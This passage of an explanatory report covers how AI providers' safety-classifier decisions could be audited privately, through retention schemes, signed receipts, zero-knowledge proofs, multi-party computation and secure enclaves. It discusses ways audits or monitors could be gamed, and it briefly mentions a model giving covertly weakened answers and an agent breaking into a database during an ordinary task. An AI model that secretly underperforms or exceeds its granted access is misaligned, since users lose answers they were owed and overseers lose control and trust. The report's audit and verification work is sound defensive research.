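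A customer can choose its own storage, its own keys or fully automated review without taking the other two, so an auditor would have to ask which of these each customer had chosen. On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment. The auditor might then need help from Anthropic, the cloud company and the customer to reconstruct one decision.

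Neither system was available to everyone by December 2026. OpenAI had been rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases since September 22. By November 25, Anthropic had opened a public beta to eligible organisations on its own platform, Amazon's services and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

| Arrangement | What text survives | Where it is stored | Can the provider's staff read it? |
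|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default API logs | Prompts and responses may be kept, usually up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Referred or sampled interactions, for 30 days | Customer's cloud storage | Only what the customer shares |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample | OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content | OpenAI | Yes |
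| Anthropic, default for Fable and Mythos 5 models | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Anthropic or the cloud company | A few approved reviewers, through controlled access |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Traffic used for monitoring | Customer's cloud storage | No, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

### What an auditor could do with these records

Both companies built these systems to detect misuse. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who cautioned that Private Safety Processing does not give a company a forensic record and that OpenAI never claimed it did. He said the August dispute was about where evidence should be kept. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. With Enterprise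 Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's arrangement.

An auditor would have to compare OpenAI's index with the records in the customer's storage account, which could help to test whether the record is complete. If the index points to 500 records and the auditor finds 480, then 20 are missing and somebody has to explain why. The auditor couldn't detect that loss from the storage account alone. However, an auditor can't use the index to find gaps among interactions that the system never selected.

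The auditor would also need to know that the surviving records are authentic. A storage reference shows where a record should be, but a customer might have replaced the contents to hide something. A provider could guard against this by keeping, in its index, a cryptographic commitment to each record.

An alert also describes a pattern across several interactions, whereas the auditor wants to know why the system allowed or denied a particular request. The alert's category and severity don't identify the classifier version, the policy in force or the account's permissions at the time. Without those details, the auditor could not check faithful execution.

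The customers who agree to take part may also be unrepresentative. A company has more reason to share its records if it has suffered many wrong denials than if an employee has misused the model. It also may not be free to decide, because the text can belong to a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients. An audit based on volunteers could therefore make wrong denials look too common and wrong allowances too rare, even if every record is genuine.

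### Proving that a disclosed conversation is real

Individual users can also show their conversations to an auditor. The auditor then needs a way to detect fakes, because anyone can edit a screenshot of a refusal.

Messaging services faced this problem when they adopted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A recipient who gets a threat can report it, but the service never saw the original and can't tell whether the recipient made it up. Facebook introduced *message franking* in 2016 to address this problem. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart (2017) formally analyzed the method in *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption*.

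Suppose Alice sends Bob a message *m*. Her app picks a random secret *k* and computes a commitment:

C = HMAC(k, m)

HMAC is a standard hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. The app encrypts *m* and *k* together and sends the result along with *C*. The service can't read the message, but it can see *C*. It uses a secret key of its own, *s*, to make a tag:

T = HMAC(s, C ‖ sender ‖ recipient ‖ time)

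The symbol ‖ means the items are joined. Bob's app decrypts the message, recomputes *C* from *m* and *k*, and rejects the message if the values differ. If Bob later reports the message, he sends the service *m*, *k*, *C* and *T*. The service recomputes *C* and *T* to confirm that Alice sent this text to Bob at that time. It learns nothing about the messages Bob doesn't report.

Grubbs and colleagues defined two guarantees that such a scheme needs. *Receiver binding* means that Bob can't report a message that Alice never sent, because he would have to find a different text and secret that produce the same *C*. *Sender binding* means that Alice can't send a message that Bob's app accepts but he can't report.

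Ordinary encryption doesn't always guarantee that a record can be opened in only one way. In *Fast Message Franking* (2018), Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues constructed an encrypted file that opened as one picture under one key and a different picture under another. They could use it to send an abusive image through Facebook's system so that the recipient's report contained only the harmless picture. Facebook fixed the flaw. With some common encryption methods, whoever encrypts an audit log could likewise prepare a record to open in two ways, so an auditor needs either an encryption method that commits to the record's contents or a separate commitment to them.

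An equivalent for AI conversations would need several changes. In message franking, the service checks a dispute between two users, whereas an AI provider is itself a party to the conversation and its own decision is in dispute. Under Facebook's scheme, only the holder of the secret *s* can check the tag *T*, so a provider using it could deny that a tag was valid. The provider would instead have to issue a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key.

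The provider could send the user a signed receipt with every response. It would contain the moderation decision, the model that answered, the classifier and policy versions, the relevant account settings, the time and a commitment to the input. To appeal, the user would give the auditor the conversation, the receipt and the secret that opens the commitment. The auditor could then confirm that the provider had received this input and reported this decision. The receipt would not prove that the named classifier had run, since the provider fills in that field.

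A signature weakens privacy because anyone who stole the conversation and its receipt could prove to anyone else that the conversation was genuine. In *Asymmetric Message Franking*, Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) proposed a solution for messaging. A chosen moderator can verify a report, but nobody else can tell the evidence from a forgery. An AI provider could make the auditor the chosen moderator.

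Users may also lack part of the input, such as a developer's hidden instructions. The provider could make a separate commitment to each part, and the user and the developer could each reveal their own part. If the developer refused, the auditor could confirm that the user's words were genuine but might still be unable to judge the decision.

A receipt also wouldn't stop users from leaving out the turns that hurt their case. Each receipt could include a hash of the previous one, so that a missing turn would break the chain. A user could still withhold a whole conversation, or open a new one for the request they wanted to show. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement of its storage system mentions such receipts.

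### What appeals can reveal

Outside appeals bodies already review moderation decisions on social media. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, hears disputes between users and platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its first transparency report, from September 2025, covers more than 1,500 decisions, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them. That figure includes default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't supply the content in dispute. Some of the reversals therefore reflect a missing record rather than a finding that the platform was wrong.

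Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram, also reverses most of the decisions it examines. In 2021 it overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases. But the board received more than a million appeals that year and picked difficult or important ones, so the 70% reversal rate is not an estimate of Meta's error rate.

Even a body that heard every appeal and never made a mistake would get a misleading rate, because people who think they were wronged are more likely to appeal. Let *W* be the number of wrong denials and *R* the number of right ones. If a share *a* of the wrongly denied users appeal, and a share *b* of the rightly denied, then

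reversal rate = aW / (aW + bR)

In the worked example, 21,000 of the 30,000 denials (70%) were wrong. If 5% of wrongly denied users and 1% of correctly denied users appealed, the body would receive 1,050 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones, and would reverse 92% of the decisions it reviewed. If a much better provider made only 3,000 wrong denials out of 30,000 (10%), the body would still reverse 36% of the decisions it reviewed, given the same appeal rates.

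An auditor could correct for this if *a* and *b* were known, but estimating them requires a random sample of denials, which would give the error rate directly. Appeals do establish a minimum number of wrong denials, which is 1,050 in the first case. They also provide examples of mistakes that a small random sample could miss, such as a policy clause that repeatedly causes wrong denials for people in one profession.

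Many wrong denials will never lead to an appeal. A user whose request is blocked can rephrase it in a few seconds, which is much easier than filing a complaint. Others, like those who received Fable 5's covertly weakened answers, may not know there was anything to appeal.

Wrong allowances are even rarer in appeals, because the users got what they asked for. On social media, other people can partly make up for this by reporting harmful posts they see. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes from people whose reports the platform rejected, so it can also find content that should have come down. Usually no one else sees an AI conversation, so the victim of a cyberattack that a model helped plan would not have the conversation to show an auditor.

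The main exception is misuse that harms the customer itself. A company may discover that a thief used its stolen credentials, or that an AI agent broke into an internal database while carrying out an ordinary task. Pogorelec writes that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can help detect unauthorised access by agents. In these cases the company has the record of the conversation and good reason to ask why the provider's classifiers allowed it. It may still prefer to fix the problem quietly, because showing the record to an auditor would mean disclosing the break-in.

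## Can a zero-knowledge proof show that a decision was right?

A zero-knowledge proof could let an auditor confirm that the classifier ran as specified without reading the prompt or inspecting the classifier. A classifier that ran as specified can still give a wrong answer, and cryptography helps an auditor check the answer only in special cases.

### What the provider proves

Before making any decisions, the provider publishes a commitment C_W to the classifier's weights W and a commitment C_P to the policy version P, which includes the score t at which the system blocks a request. With each decision, it publishes a commitment C_x to the input x, meaning everything the classifier read. Each commitment uses its own random secret, written r below. For a decision d, the provider proves this statement:

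> The provider knows W, P, x, r_W, r_P and r_x such that
>
> Com(W, r_W) = C_W, Com(P, r_P) = C_P, Com(x, r_x) = C_x,
>
> and d is "deny" if f(W, P, x) ≥ t and "allow" otherwise.

Here Com is the commitment function, and f is the formula the classifier uses to compute a score. The auditor sees only the three commitments and the decision. If the decision also depends on the account's settings, those belong in x.

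Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, take the policy text as input alongside the request, so the text is part of the calculation. Others learned the policy in training and don't use the document when they score a request. For those, C_P records which policy the provider said it was applying, but the proof can't show that the weights follow it.

To prove the statement, the provider first turns the classifier into arithmetic. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain that software can rewrite any computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around on a clock. Take a toy classifier with inputs 5 and 4, weights 3 and −2, and a blocking threshold of 6. Its constraints are:

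a = 3 × 5

b = −2 × 4

s = a + b

s − 6 ≥ 0

The score is 7, so the decision is to deny. The first three constraints are already sums and products. For the last one, the prover writes s − 6 in binary and shows that every digit z satisfies z(z − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Neural networks contain steps that are awkward to express as sums and products, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these steps, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

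A real classifier produces millions or billions of constraints, too many for the auditor to check one at a time. The prover encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials, commits to them, and combines the constraints into one equation. The equation is true at every point if all the constraints hold, but if any constraint fails, the number of points where it is true is at most the polynomial's degree, so testing one random point is enough. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible points, a false statement would pass less than once in 10 trillion attempts.

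The prover computes the test point by hashing everything it has committed to, so it can't choose a convenient one and the auditor doesn't have to take part. Random masks hide the values that the prover reveals at that point. The auditor's software then checks the equation against the commitments and accepts or rejects the proof.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If a classifier is flawed, the provider can produce valid proofs for wrong decisions. In the worked example, the provider could prove that its classifier produced all 30,000 denials, and the auditor would still not know how many were mistakes.

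The proof also establishes only the result of a calculation, not what happened on the provider's computers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the responses of commercial language models, notes that the provider shows that it holds a record of a compliant computation, not which chip performed it. A provider could use a classifier that needs less computation during busy hours and run the approved one afterwards to make the proofs. If the two disagreed, it couldn't prove the decision that the user received. The proof is therefore good enough for most audits, provided the auditor has separate evidence of what the user received, such as a signed receipt.

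A larger gap is that the provider could rerun the monitor until it got the verdict it wanted, then prove that run. A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict usually picks its words partly at random, so it may allow a request on one run and deny it on the next. Song's system commits the provider to a rule for picking words but doesn't stop the provider from trying many values for its own share of the randomness. Kroll and colleagues' condition that no interested party control a random choice would rule this out. The provider could meet that condition by having the monitor always pick the most probable word, or by combining its random number with one from the user after both had committed to their numbers.

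Showing that the input is authentic requires an additional mechanism, because the provider makes C_x. The provider could invent a prompt that the classifier handles well, commit to it, and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the user's software could compute C_x and sign it with a key that the provider doesn't hold. This suits businesses that call the model from their own software. It would do less for people who use the provider's app, since the provider writes the program that holds the key. A provider could also open its own accounts and sign easy requests, which would make its error rate look lower than it is.

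To keep a complete record, the provider could enter every commitment and decision in a public log that it can add to but not edit. A *Merkle tree* condenses the log into a single value, the root. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until only the root remains, which the provider publishes. Showing that a log of 10 million entries contains a particular one takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, so users could easily check that their own receipts are in the log.

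How well this works depends on how many people check. If the provider left out 15,000 denials and one affected user in 100 looked for their entry, about 150 people would notice. If it left out only 100, there is a 37% chance that nobody would notice. An app that checked every receipt automatically would make even small omissions risky for the provider.

### Most systems hide the weights from someone who knows the prompt

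The best-known recent system is FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. The user checks the proof, already has the prompt, and wants to know which model answered. Song's verifier also has the request and the response. These systems keep the weights secret, but an auditor of moderation decisions must not see the prompt either.

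In principle, the designers would only need to move the prompt to the hidden side of the statement and add constraints that check it against C_x. Hashing a page of text takes very little computation compared with running a model with billions of parameters, so the added computation should be small. But the published speeds were measured without this change, which an audit needs.

Hiding the prompt also makes errors in the prover matter more. Anthropic and its collaborators proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. The prover has no such formal checks, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A faulty prover can't get a false statement past a sound verifier, but it could leak the input, because the prover adds the random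 masks that hide it. An auditor trying to protect users would therefore have to inspect the prover closely.

### What proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM was among the first systems to prove the output of a language model with billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that one zkLLM proof took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, the model from which Meta built its first Llama Guard safety classifier.

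FlashProve is far faster. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). On a single H100, a data-centre GPU, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second, so a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but this is done only once for about every 16 million requests. Proving a response still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it.

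| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | 17 s |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | 8 MB | 0.01 s |

These times aren't directly comparable, because the models and hardware differ. *Sable* (2026) adjusts for model size and the number of tokens, which gives 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for zkLLM and 0.56 per active parameter and token for FlashProve. That 54-fold improvement is partly due to better chips. *Sable*'s own system took 0.48 to 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it is not yet zero-knowledge, so it couldn't hide a prompt. Smaller models don't need a GPU. zkGPT (2025) proved the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor.

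FlashProve's figures give a rough idea of how much computation an audit would take. Suppose the classifier takes as much computation to run as Maverick and each request has 1,024 tokens. The auditor could ask for proofs of all 10 million decisions in the month or of a random sample of 900.

| | 900 decisions | 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time on one H100 | 2.3 hours | 3 years |
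| Total size of the proofs | 17 GB | 188 TB |
| Verification, one after another | 4.3 hours | 5.4 years |

Proving everything would take about 36 GPUs running all month, which a large provider could afford. At zkLLM's speed on Llama-2-7B, it would have taken about 1,500. Many safety classifiers are much smaller than Maverick, so they would presumably need fewer GPUs.

Still, the sample achieves nearly as much. If the provider must finalize its log before the auditor draws 900 decisions, and can prove all of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.33% of the month's decisions differ from the approved classifier's. That could still mean 33,000 exceptions. A provider that used a different classifier for a handful of accounts would probably go undetected, so an auditor worried about particular customers would have to sample them separately.

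Sampling also lets the provider answer immediately, keep the data it would need for a proof, and make the proof only if someone challenges the decision. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) calls this strategy "predict, then prove". (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages.) Predicting first and proving later conflicts with zero data retention, since a provider that has deleted the input can't prove anything about it. The provider would have to finish the proof before deleting the input, or get the input back from the customer and check it against C_x.

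Proving a single challenged decision takes more GPU time per case than proving a large sample. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 17 tokens a second for one request, against 111 when it proves 24 together. An appeal about one 1,024-token request would therefore take about a minute of GPU time.

Request length is a more serious obstacle than speed. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, but a request with attached files can contain many thousands. A rival system from the company Attestable accepts up to 16,000 tokens on the Gemma 4 31B model, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but Attestable has not published the proving time or named its proof system.

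A provider may also need several proofs for one decision. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next and suggests giving each its own commitment. For a monitor like the one OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, the provider would have to prove the fast classifier's result, the reasoning model's verdict, and the rule that connects them.

Engineers can shorten the wait by splitting a proof into parts. *zkComposer* (2026) proves parts of a model separately and in parallel, which made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster. *NanoZK* (2026) makes one proof per layer, each about 7 kB. To link the parts, the prover commits to the values that pass between them. *zkComposer* masks these commitments. Otherwise, an outsider might be able to test guesses at a short prompt by computing the first set of values for each guess and comparing the result with the commitment.

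Another approach takes less computation but gives up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the provider commit to every intermediate value, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then open a small selection for checking. The verifier sees some of the weights and some of the values computed from the prompt. That may be acceptable to a user who wrote the prompt, but the opened values could leak information about the prompt to an auditor who shouldn't have it. A secure enclave can also check decisions with much less computation than a full proof, though the auditor must then trust the chip's maker.

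### Why the proved model can differ from the served one

AI models usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they are handling, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at different times.

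Proof systems work with whole numbers, so developers usually convert the model to a whole-number version and prove that version's computation instead. Song points out that the two versions diverge on long inputs and wherever two outcomes are nearly tied. For a classifier, this can happen when a score is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the served classifier denies a request with a score of 0.5004, but the whole-number version gives 0.4997. The provider acted honestly but can't prove the denial. If the auditor excuses such failures as rounding errors, a dishonest provider can use the same excuse.

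A failed proof also reveals to the auditor that the hidden prompt's score was probably near the threshold. Song shows that if such failures occur at any rate above zero, an observer can learn about the hidden data by making enough queries.

One remedy is to run the safety classifier with exactly the same arithmetic as the prover. *Sable* specifies every rounding step, so a provider that followed it would have no discrepancy. The provider would have to give up some of the shortcuts that make serving fast, which is easier to accept for a small classifier than for the main model.

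Song instead does not change the served model and allows for rounding. The prover checks a random selection of steps, and each step passes if its error is no larger than the rounding error expected from the hardware. In tests on five models, honest computation passed all of the roughly 3.8 million checks. However, the guarantee leaves room for cheating because by default it covers only responses in which at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are wrong.

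Those settings are meant to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, and they work poorly for moderation. If a monitor writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token verdict, replacing "allow" with "deny" changes 0.5% of the tokens. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much proving work and still wouldn't cover that change. A version for audits would have to check the verdict every time instead of leaving it to chance.

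### Proving an error rate

South and colleagues use proofs to check a claim about a whole test set. The provider commits to its weights, runs the model on a set of labelled examples, and makes a proof for each result. It can publish all the results, or make a further proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the stated accuracy follows from them:

accuracy = (number of cases where f(W, xᵢ) gives the label yᵢ) / N

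The second option keeps the individual results hidden. For moderation, where overall accuracy is uninformative, the same method could instead prove how many denials and how many allowances were right or wrong.

South and colleagues' examples were small. Proofs for a toy language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a 219 GB file of setup data. With newer systems, proofs for a test set of a few thousand cases look manageable even for a large classifier.

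The inputs and labels can be hidden too, if the provider commits to the test set and proves the result on that set. But such a proof shows very little by itself, because a provider could label every denial as right, commit to those labels, and prove that its precision is 100%. South and colleagues acknowledge that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum".

Someone independent therefore has to vouch for the test set. The auditor would draw cases at random from the log, and reviewers outside the provider would label them and sign a commitment to the cases and labels together. The proof would then show that the committed classifier has the stated error rate on the signed set. The reviewers still have to read the inputs, but the proof lets regulators, customers and courts check the error rate calculation without reading them.

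The method becomes more useful when the provider updates its classifier, because the provider can prove the new version's error rates on the same signed cases without anyone rereading the prompts. The provider could, however, train the classifier on those cases, since it needs both the inputs and the labels to produce the proof. The auditor can limit this risk by keeping the labels secret. The provider then proves only what the new version decides for each committed input, and the auditor privately compares those decisions with the labels.

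An auditor who keeps requesting totals can also learn about individual cases. If the classifier was right about 270 of 900 cases, and about 269 after the auditor removed one case, it was right about the removed case. To prevent this, the provider and the auditor would have to agree in advance on which sets of cases to total.

ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can check more than error rates. As Scaramuzza and colleagues describe it, the provider first proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset, then lets auditors run functions of their choice over the hidden data and weights. Examples include looking for censorship, checking for copyrighted material, and testing whether an output changes when one feature of the input does. A moderation auditor could use the last kind of test to check whether a classifier treats a question differently when the writer mentions being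 a nurse. These tests work because a programmer can state the property exactly, but nobody can do that for most of a moderation policy.

### Sharing the computation among several parties

A zero-knowledge proof hides data from the verifier, but the prover must have all of that data. With the storage systems that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer, the customer may hold the prompt while the provider holds the classifier, and neither wants to share its part. *Multi-party computation* lets them compute a result together while each keeps its own data secret.

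It works by splitting each number into random-looking shares. To share the number 7 among three computers using arithmetic that wraps around at 100, the software might give them 62, 31 and 14, which add up to 107, which wraps around to 7. No two of the computers can work out the number from their shares. To add two hidden numbers, each computer adds its own shares. To multiply them, the computers must exchange messages, and a neural network needs billions of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the method's overhead to this communication.

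Arc, a system that Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, designed for audits after the fact, limits the expense by sharing the computation only when someone asks for an audit. When the model gives a result, the client receives a receipt with commitments to the training data, the model, the input and the result, along with signatures from the parties. If the client later requests an audit, the process is as follows:

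1. The client enters the original input and result as shares, and the provider and the owners of the training data enter theirs.
2. The computers check the signatures and confirm that everything matches the commitments in the receipt.
3. If something doesn't match, the protocol identifies who supplied it.
4. If everything matches, the computers run an audit function from an agreed list and give the client the answer.

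The check in the second step had been the bottleneck. Lycklama and colleagues' version was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested, and its commitments were up to a million times smaller.

Naming the culprit is valuable for moderation because a provider that wanted to stop an embarrassing audit couldn't enter a different classifier and blame the customer for the failure. But the secrecy requires either at least one of the computers or more than half of them to be honest, depending on the variant, so the provider, the customer and the auditor might each run one.

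Arc doesn't remove the need for zero-knowledge proofs. When AI providers run their classifiers on readable text, as they normally do, Arc's receipt must include a proof that the committed model produced the result. Clients also start the audits, so audits have the same selection problem as appeals. Finally, an audit function is a program that can show a customer which words in a prompt raised the score, but human reviewers can't read a prompt that exists only as shares.

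### Matching against a fixed list

A proof comes closest to showing that a decision was right when the policy is a list. Online services find known images of child sexual abuse by computing a fingerprint of each picture, called a *perceptual hash*, and checking it against a list of hashes of known images. Resizing or compressing the picture changes its hash little or not at all. "Block the image if its hash is on the list" is an exact rule, so proving that the system followed it also proves that the system made the decision the policy requires.

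*Private hash matching* checks pictures against a list of known images without showing users the list or showing the service the pictures that don't match. Apple proposed such a system for iCloud Photos in 2021 and later abandoned it. Among other objections, critics warned that governments could get political material added to the list, which outsiders could not inspect.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols that address some of these concerns. One lets outside groups, such as child-protection organisations, certify that they approve the hidden list. Another lets the service prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it. The third ensures that users eventually find out if the system wrongly flagged their content.

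The proof that a picture is absent from the list shows why this takes so much less computation than proving a classifier's output. In a design like Apple's, the service publishes each hash h on its list in disguised form, as H(h)ᵏ, where H turns the hash into an element of a mathematical group and k is a secret number. Nobody can feasibly recover k or the hashes. To show that a picture with hash y is absent, the service publishes H(y)ᵏ and a short zero-knowledge proof that it used the same k. Anyone can then search the published list for that value. This adds about 100 bytes and a few simple operations, and the service doesn't have to prove that it ran a neural network correctly. Scheffler and colleagues consider all three protocols efficient enough for practical use.

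Even here, people must judge whether each picture on the list is illegal, and the certifying groups vouch for those judgements much as reviewers vouch for labels. Two different pictures can also have the same perceptual hash, so the system can follow its rule correctly and still block a lawful photograph. AI providers can use the method for uploaded images that are already known. For a new image or a question about a pathogen, there is no list to match against, so the provider has to rely on a classifier.

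## Can a secure enclave check decisions without exposing inputs?

A provider can run a safety classifier inside a secure enclave and use attestation to show which program ran. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the chip and anyone who can physically reach the machine. Neither method can show that the decision was right.

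The prompt has to be readable inside the enclave because models can't yet run on encrypted text at a practical speed. According to *OpenPcc*, the cryptography still adds too much overhead for large language models.

### How attestation works

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the maker of Claude, sets out how a user or an auditor can come to trust an enclave they have never seen. In outline:

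1. The developers let the other parties inspect the enclave program.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the *measurement*.
3. The enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the public key.
4. The user's or auditor's software checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the program that the parties inspected.
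5. If both checks pass, the software encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can open it. For a stored record, it releases the record's key in the same way.
6. The enclave decrypts the data, runs the program, and releases only the outputs that the parties agreed on.

The public key has to be in the signed report. Otherwise, the provider could pass on a genuine enclave report while receiving the prompts on an ordinary computer. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a similar defence against old reports. The user's phone sends a random number with each connection and rejects any report that doesn't contain it.

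The auditor also needs to know that the measured program matches the source code. Whoever compiles the program could add a function that copies out prompts, and the source code would still look harmless. To prevent this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a *reproducible build*, in which the same source always compiles to exactly the same file. Each party can then compile the program and compare hashes. Without one, specialists have to compare the compiled program with the source, which takes more work.

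Even then, the auditor might not know which classifier ran. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that receives the model's weights after it starts. That program could load a strict classifier one day and a lax one the next without its measurement changing. To establish faithful execution, the attestation must also cover the weights, the blocking threshold and any policy text the classifier reads. Meta's enclaves hash each model and set of instructions at load time and add the hashes to the attestation.

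### Extending the enclave to graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. The prompt therefore has to leave the main processor's enclave without becoming readable on the way.

Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have enclave features. In Meta's system, the enclave on the main processor requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from Nvidia. If the report doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the two chips set up an encrypted connection.

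A provider can also give the main processor's enclave exclusive use of a GPU that lacks these features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight" because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

The H100 has weaknesses too. It doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast links that connect GPUs when a model is too big for one. Meta argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of the links make interception difficult, and it is considering newer Nvidia hardware that encrypts the links. Many safety classifiers fit on a single GPU, so a provider could avoid the link problem by running the classifier on its own GPU.

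### Making the original decision in an enclave

Providers could use enclaves to make moderation decisions or to re-check stored decisions later. With the first approach, the user's device encrypts the prompt to the enclave, and the classifier runs there before the model answers. The provider can't read the prompt, so it can't secretly send it to a cheaper classifier elsewhere. The enclave also receives exactly what the device sent, which is better evidence of an authentic input than a log the provider wrote.

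The enclave could also issue the signed receipts described earlier. The inspected program, not the provider, would fill in the classifier version and sign the receipt with a key that exists only inside the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design, in which the enclave returns each answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the response and the model's score in an earlier audit. A user who gets a bad answer can show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

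A complete record is harder to guarantee. The enclave could number its receipts, but the provider controls the power and the network, so the provider could shut the enclave down, start a new one that counts from zero, and discard the old receipts. Enclaves of this kind usually have no permanent storage, so a new one has no record of what an earlier one did. An auditor would still need a public log and users who check it.

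Some privacy features of enclave services also make moderation and auditing harder. Meta sends each new connection through another company's relay, so its servers select an enclave without identifying the user. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a commercial service that uses the same technique. But if the sender is anonymous, a classifier can't give a verified biology lab looser limits than a stranger. An anonymous credential could solve this by proving that the sender belongs to an approved group without revealing who they are. Meta already uses such credentials to confirm that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app.

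Meta's enclaves also do not retain a request after it ends, so they could miss an attack spread across many conversations. This kind of attack led Anthropic to require 30-day retention.

Finally, Meta hides the classifiers' results from itself. It even conceals the amount of traffic between the enclave that coordinates a request and the classification models, because a change in traffic could reveal the result. This protects users well, but Meta can't then give an auditor a list of denials, or perhaps even a count. A service built for audits would have to release some totals.

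### Re-checking stored decisions later

In the second approach, the provider makes decisions as it does now, someone keeps the encrypted records, and an auditor's program later examines them in an enclave. This approach would suit the storage systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026, in which customers can hold both the records and the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe key-management software that releases a key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. A customer could use it to give the audit program access to 900 records without letting the auditor or the provider read them.

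The provider would send the classifier's weights to the enclave under the same protection. The program would run the classifier on each record and compare the result with the logged decision. The auditor might then learn only that 894 of the 900 decisions matched. The customer, the provider and the auditor would each inspect the program beforehand. The customer could stop the audit by withholding the keys, as could the provider by withholding the weights.

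Unlike most zero-knowledge systems, the enclave can use the same floating-point arithmetic as the live service, but scores could still vary slightly between runs. For each mismatch, the auditor should therefore record how far the score was from the threshold. This record should stay inside the enclave because a list of individual scores would reveal more about the prompts.

As with proofs, the audit program can detect altered records only if it has commitments made at the time of the decision, and missing records only if it has an independent log.

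The parties also have to limit what leaves the enclave. A count between 0 and 900 carries less than 10 bits of information, too little to contain two ordinary characters of text, but a 1,000-character explanation of a mismatch could reproduce an entire short prompt. Meta's service lets some text out through web search. When its model needs current information, it can send up to five searches of 100 characters each to Meta's ordinary servers in readable form. Users can see the searches and turn the feature off, but while it is on, up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave the enclave for each prompt.

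A provider that operates the audit enclave could run the program several times and publish only the best result, which would still have a valid attestation. To prevent this, the auditor could issue a single-use code for each audit and treat a missing result as a failure.

### Which AI services use enclaves?

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as companies with enclave-based AI services in production. It argues that these services offer weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption because users must still trust the chipmaker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

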